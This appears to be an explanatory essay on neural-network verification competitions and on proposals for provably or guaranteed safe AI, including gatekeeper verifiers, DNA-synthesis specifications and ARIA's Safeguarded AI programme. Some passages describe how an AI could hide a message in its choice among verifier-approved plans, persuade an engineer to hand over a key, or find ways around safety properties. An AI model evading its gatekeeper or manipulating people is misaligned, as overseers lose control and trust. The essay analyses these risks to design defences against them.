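In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. Reluplex had taken days on some of them. The best current tools rely mainly on bounds that they pass from layer to layer, and split cases only when the bounds are too loose. In the two-unit network, when x is between 1 and 2, both units have values between 0 and 1, which shows only that y is between 0 and 2. If the verifier also keeps the formulas x − 1 and 2 − x, it can add them to show that y is exactly 1. Graphics chips can calculate such bounds for thousands of cases at once.

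*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses such bounds, won that year's competition. The verifier won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

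No separate program checks the steps behind these results, as one does for seL4's machine-checked proof, so the whole verifier has to be trusted. If a verifier reports a proof, the competition accepts it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. By this standard, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer, Vibecheck gave none, and NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, gave 94. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. In 2026 they also tightened the rules on rounding, because under the old ones a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could both have counted as correct.

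Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest network in the 2026 problems is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and constants. The networks that generate vehicle images have up to 68 million, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems involving them, but only five input numbers could vary. Problems in which thousands of pixels can change are much harder. Ladner and colleagues list two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with only about 70,000 weights each. Their designers shrank them to make proof feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly.

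Training a network to be provable also makes it less accurate. One competition network for small photographs is right 83.5 per cent of the time, and a verifier could prove that 66 per cent of its answers were right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. The version trained to withstand 8 steps is right only 57 per cent of the time, with proofs for 35 per cent of its answers.

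Very little has been proved about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Its method tries to certify that the most likely next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change by at most 0.002, and it did so for 40 per cent of 50 samples. The method estimates how far the network departs from a linear approximation and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had allowed false certificates. The researchers checked the larger factor by sampling, so the certificates are not strict proofs. Replacing one word with another would normally change the numbers by far more than 0.002, and a certificate does not show that the next word is true or harmless.

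### Do small changes have small effects?

Dijkstra claimed that no measure of distance in computing relates small changes to small effects. This is false for continuous programs such as sorting, and it is also false for ReLU networks. Their scores are continuous in the input and also in the weights, which are the closest thing a network has to program text. Training depends on this continuity, because improving a network through tiny adjustments would not work if each adjustment had unpredictable effects.

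But people act on the advice, not the scores, and the advice can change abruptly. In the two-unit network, moving x from 2.2 to 2.201 raises y by a thousandth and changes the advice from "no turn" to "turn". Jia and Rinard prove that continuity makes such abrupt changes unavoidable. If a continuous network robustly gives one answer at one input and a different answer at another, then for any margin, however small, there is an input between them where the first answer is still robust, but by less than that margin. Their attack starts from inputs like these.

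Continuity also fails for very small changes. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth, rounding made the network's scores vary erratically, even though the exact formula was linear over that range. Dijkstra's remark about single bits still applies to the stored weights. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit of the weight 0.5 can turn it into about 1.7 × 10^38.

A tester could trust a network between two tested inputs, as with Dijkstra's hammer, only after learning how sharply its output can change with its input. In the two-unit network, y never changes by more than x does, so tests at steps of 0.1 determine y everywhere to within 0.05. For a large network, multiplying the steepest slopes of the layers together gives an upper limit on the slope of the whole network, but this limit is usually far too high to be useful. Finding a lower one takes the same kind of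 reasoning about every input that verifiers use to prove robustness.

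## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Researchers can prove very little about a large language model, but two related proposals would make that matter less. Both would require a proof about an AI model's output before that output can affect anything outside the computer. They are the most ambitious version of Dijkstra's hope, because they extend proof from programs to laboratories, aircraft and power grids.

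### No proof, no action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would apply the same rule to machines. In their main example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA machine, the drones and the chips that run the AI model would not operate without a proof of safety.

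An AI model that nobody trusts could write a safety proof, because a machine can check it. Since no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". But a proof shows only what is impossible in a model of the system. The proof of seL4, for example, makes assumptions about memory that a Rowhammer attack violates. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs about the hardware too, including proofs that it detects tampering.

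They also argue that this is the only safe course. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem implies only that the property fails in some situation that fits the axioms, and that situation may not be the real one. Suppose a drone flies in a sealed warehouse where the air is always still, but the axioms don't mention wind. Nobody can prove that the drone never hits a wall, because the axioms allow a gale that would never occur there.

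Tegmark and Omohundro expect that a neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then convert what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. People would generally deploy this code instead of the network, because neural networks look too messy to verify.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader plan. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

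Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales, from which these are examples:

| Part | Weak | Strong | Most ambitious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Plain language, interpreted by an AI model | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want in every situation |
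| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a valid limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier can check either the AI system itself or each of its outputs. When it checks outputs, it acts as a gatekeeper, and nobody has to understand the network that proposed them. This answers one of the objections from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, he said that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal verification. In a comment on a later post, Omohundro agreed that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical, and said this was why both papers focus on gatekeepers.

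An AI model could still hide information in an answer that the gatekeeper accepts. If 1,024 different plans all meet the specification, the choice among them can carry a ten-bit message to an accomplice. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the verifier could also demand a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI model could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many good answers, and for those Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

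### Three specifications for a DNA machine

Laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA to order. "The machine must be safe" could mean at least three things, which require very different world models:

| The machine never makes | What the world model must describe | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sequence that is not on an approved list | The machine, its software and the ways to tamper with them | The list contains a mistake, or someone joins approved pieces together afterwards |
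| Anything that would help a virus enter a human cell | How the proteins encoded by the DNA interact with those on the surface of human cells | The DNA encodes a toxin, or a disease of crops |
| Anything that could harm people | The human body, and what people might do with the DNA | The definition of harm leaves something out |

The first specification requires a proof that, for every request, the machine compares the whole sequence with the list before it starts, and that nobody can bypass the comparison. Such a proof resembles the seL4 proof but must also cover a physical device. Knowledge of biology is needed only to draw up the list.

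Tegmark and Omohundro seemed to want the third. They wrote that design software would reject anything not "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA in humans does. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of approved sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and wanted to stop AI systems from making anything else.

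This is a good answer, but it describes a much smaller project than many readers found in the 2023 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues also go beyond a list in their DNA example. Their system would reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and its world model would have to cover how molecular structure relates to disease.

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate years of its activity in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of living matter covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann replies that safety does not require such precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.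 The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. This approach greatly reduces what the model must include, but it does so by narrowing the question, since DNA can do harm without helping a virus enter a human cell. Ammann admits that the wider plan for defence against dangerous DNA is too hard for current methods.

### Limits in place of predictions

The protein check is an example of what Ammann calls a sound overapproximation. The model must allow everything that can really happen, and may allow more. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at up to 10 metres per second, and the wind can add up to 2. The model does not predict the wind, but it does imply that the drone gets at most 12 metres closer each second. Suppose also that a simple backup controller can always stop the drone within 15 metres:

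| Distance now | Least distance after 1 second | Least distance after 2 seconds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 28 m | 16 m | The AI model keeps control |
| 38 m | 26 m | 14 m | The backup takes over after 1 second |

The AI model can plan the route in any way, because the proof depends only on the speed limit, the wind limit and the brakes. Ammann describes real designs of this type, in which the verifier looks only a few steps ahead and checks that the backup could still recover.

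This also partly answers Dickson's objection that a proof about the physical world needs detailed and complete measurements of its starting state, which are rarely available. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took a team at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof about the drone needs no such measurements, because a true limit on the wind can still be tight enough to be useful. For a crowd or an economy, the only limits anyone could vouch for might be so loose that the verifier would approve nothing. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That is too sweeping, since engineers already prove that some robots avoid collisions, but robots are far simpler than human bodies.

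Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on this, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. The reply is fair to the 2024 paper but less so to the 2023 one, which promised a "guaranteed solution to the control problem". Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6 per cent for an hour's flight, 92 per cent for a day's and practically zero for a year's.

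Ammann argues that short guarantees can still be useful, because the system can stop or switch to a safe mode unless it gets a new proof in time. But renewing the drone's proof every hour improves the figure for the year only if something detects that the model has become inaccurate, such as a monitor that compares the actual wind with the assumed limit. Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitors but says they would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" They are useful even with a proof, because they test the assumption the proof depends on. He is right, though, that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for a promise with that condition attached. Fetzer's argument also still holds in one respect, since the one-in-a-million figure does not come from the proof and has to be estimated from weather records and test flights.

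An older objection is that the laws of physics may need revision. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. Ammann limits the aim further, to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, so the approach offers no guarantee for systems that can.

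### Bridges and Mars landers

Dickson's simplest objection was that nobody had proofs like these. DNA machines and drones already exist, and a proof that they cannot do harm would be worth a lot of money. If such proofs were practical, some should have appeared by now. The closest cases he found were much weaker. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but he pointed out that they proved nothing about the landing itself.

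Ammann answers that useful applications exist or are close in aviation, railways and self-driving cars, though many concern only part of a system, as the lander's did. Dalrymple and colleagues instead point to bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The lower figure comes from counting collapses, so this encouraging analogy is evidence for theory tested by experience. The builders also wanted their bridges to stand, whereas an AI system trying to do harm could search for a design that follows every engineering rule and still fails.

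A buyer also cannot easily tell whether a proof applies to a given machine, since its circuits may differ from the ones in the proof or contain a back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic labels that tie each proof to a particular device, along with tamper-resistant hardware. A label can show that nobody has swapped the proof, but the buyer still has to trust whoever built and inspected the hardware.

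### Would anyone use it?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that ordinary code would outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, though he welcomed using AI to write proved software. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that neural networks are special in how they learn, and that ordinary code can carry out a good method just as fast once it has been found. Tegmark later conjectured that more intelligent networks will let people extract a larger share of what the networks have learned. If this conjecture is wrong, developers will have to choose between the more capable system and the one with a proof.

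He thought it equally hard to keep AI as a tool that only answers questions. Someone can ask the tool which action is best, send its answer to a robot and repeat, so "a trivial for-loop" turns it into an agent. Omohundro replied that people can get what they want from AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs, and that a gatekeeper can stop it from acting on its own. He also acknowledged that models small enough to run on phones might soon be able to do harm. A gatekeeper in a laboratory cannot control those models, so Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on rules that make every manufacturer of powerful chips install the checks.

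Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they defend the approach as feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they defend it as important. Ammann's reply is open to the same complaint, because he says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, but is unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Supporters can respond by proposing to keep such an AI system away from people and let it submit only answers that a verifier can check. This would be a real safeguard, but it would rule out most of what people now use AI for.

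### ARIA changes its plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy networks, with mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

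In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the AI part of the system. Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs.

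It later also dropped the second phase of the work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The gatekeeper was supposed to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had been so fast that it falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director by May 2026, adds in the programme's new thesis of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

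ARIA stopped most of the physical work before anyone could find out whether the mathematics would succeed, so these changes are not evidence that it failed. One early team did interview more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The reason for the change is still a serious objection to the original proposal, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it.

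### What proved software would protect

The narrower programme uses AI to write security software with machine-checked proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. ARIA now invites teams to build such components in eight-week stages and has a separate team attack the results. Each proof must come with its assumptions and a description of the attackers it covers.

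One could prove that no message gets through a firewall of this sort without a valid key, and that no malformed message can crash it or take it over. That would remove a large class of attacks, including ones that AI systems are becoming good at finding. But the record of other verified software makes it unlikely that proofs would let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely", as Ammann has suggested they might. Bugs turned up in the unverified parts of CompCert, and seL4 can still leak secrets through timing.

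An intruder can also get in with a valid key. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access without valid credentials, but they report in the same passage that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles could launch only with the correct code would have been valid, but it would not have stopped someone who guessed the code. Nor would a firewall proved correct stop an AI model from persuading an engineer to hand over the key, or from doing damage with access it had been given.

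For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds says that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter disagrees, because the leading companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a company's safeguards have no effect on a stolen copy. Better security would help prevent theft, but it would not make the model itself safer.

### Forecasts that have come due

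In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon write proofs about programs on its own, and this has largely come true. The best system they cited could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one library. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Tegmark's team was then working towards a fully verified version of Signal. A year later, Google DeepMind's agents proved the core protections of a program that uses Signal's library, though not the whole app.

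But this does not settle the dispute with Dickson, who also predicted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs. He said the greatest difficulties came earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. Ammann expected AI to help with those too, by drafting models and finding counterexamples. ARIA's new thesis is somewhat closer to Dickson's view than before. It says that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and it devotes a strand of research to helping people read and question them.

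A more direct test is still open. Someone proposed a bet under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) on whether experts can pick a lock that comes with a proof of security. The bet runs until the end of 2027, when ARIA's programme is also due to finish. A lock is a good choice because its specification is short and attackers can use any physical trick that the model omits. Hatfield-Dodds has called the whole provable-safety agenda "vaporware" but says he would love to see a demonstration.

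### Costs, missing knowledge and choices

The main obstacle to proofs about software was the amount of work they took, and AI is removing that obstacle. AI should also make it easier to model designed things, such as processors and firewalls, since their makers can say how they are meant to work. Checking that a model matches the real thing still needs care, because AI systems have described real programs as if they were the textbook versions.

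Nobody has a complete description of the link between a DNA sequence and a disease for an AI model to copy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on facts about human cells. AI may speed up the experiments that supply such facts, but those experiments would still be needed even if proofs became easier to produce.

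Some of the remaining questions are value judgments. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to decide, through deliberation, how much risk a specification should allow, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how to do that fairly. AI can make the choices clearer, for example by showing the biosafety board that two approved pieces of DNA join to form the gene for a toxin. If one of those pieces is also needed to make a medicine, the board still has to decide whether to remove it from the approved list.
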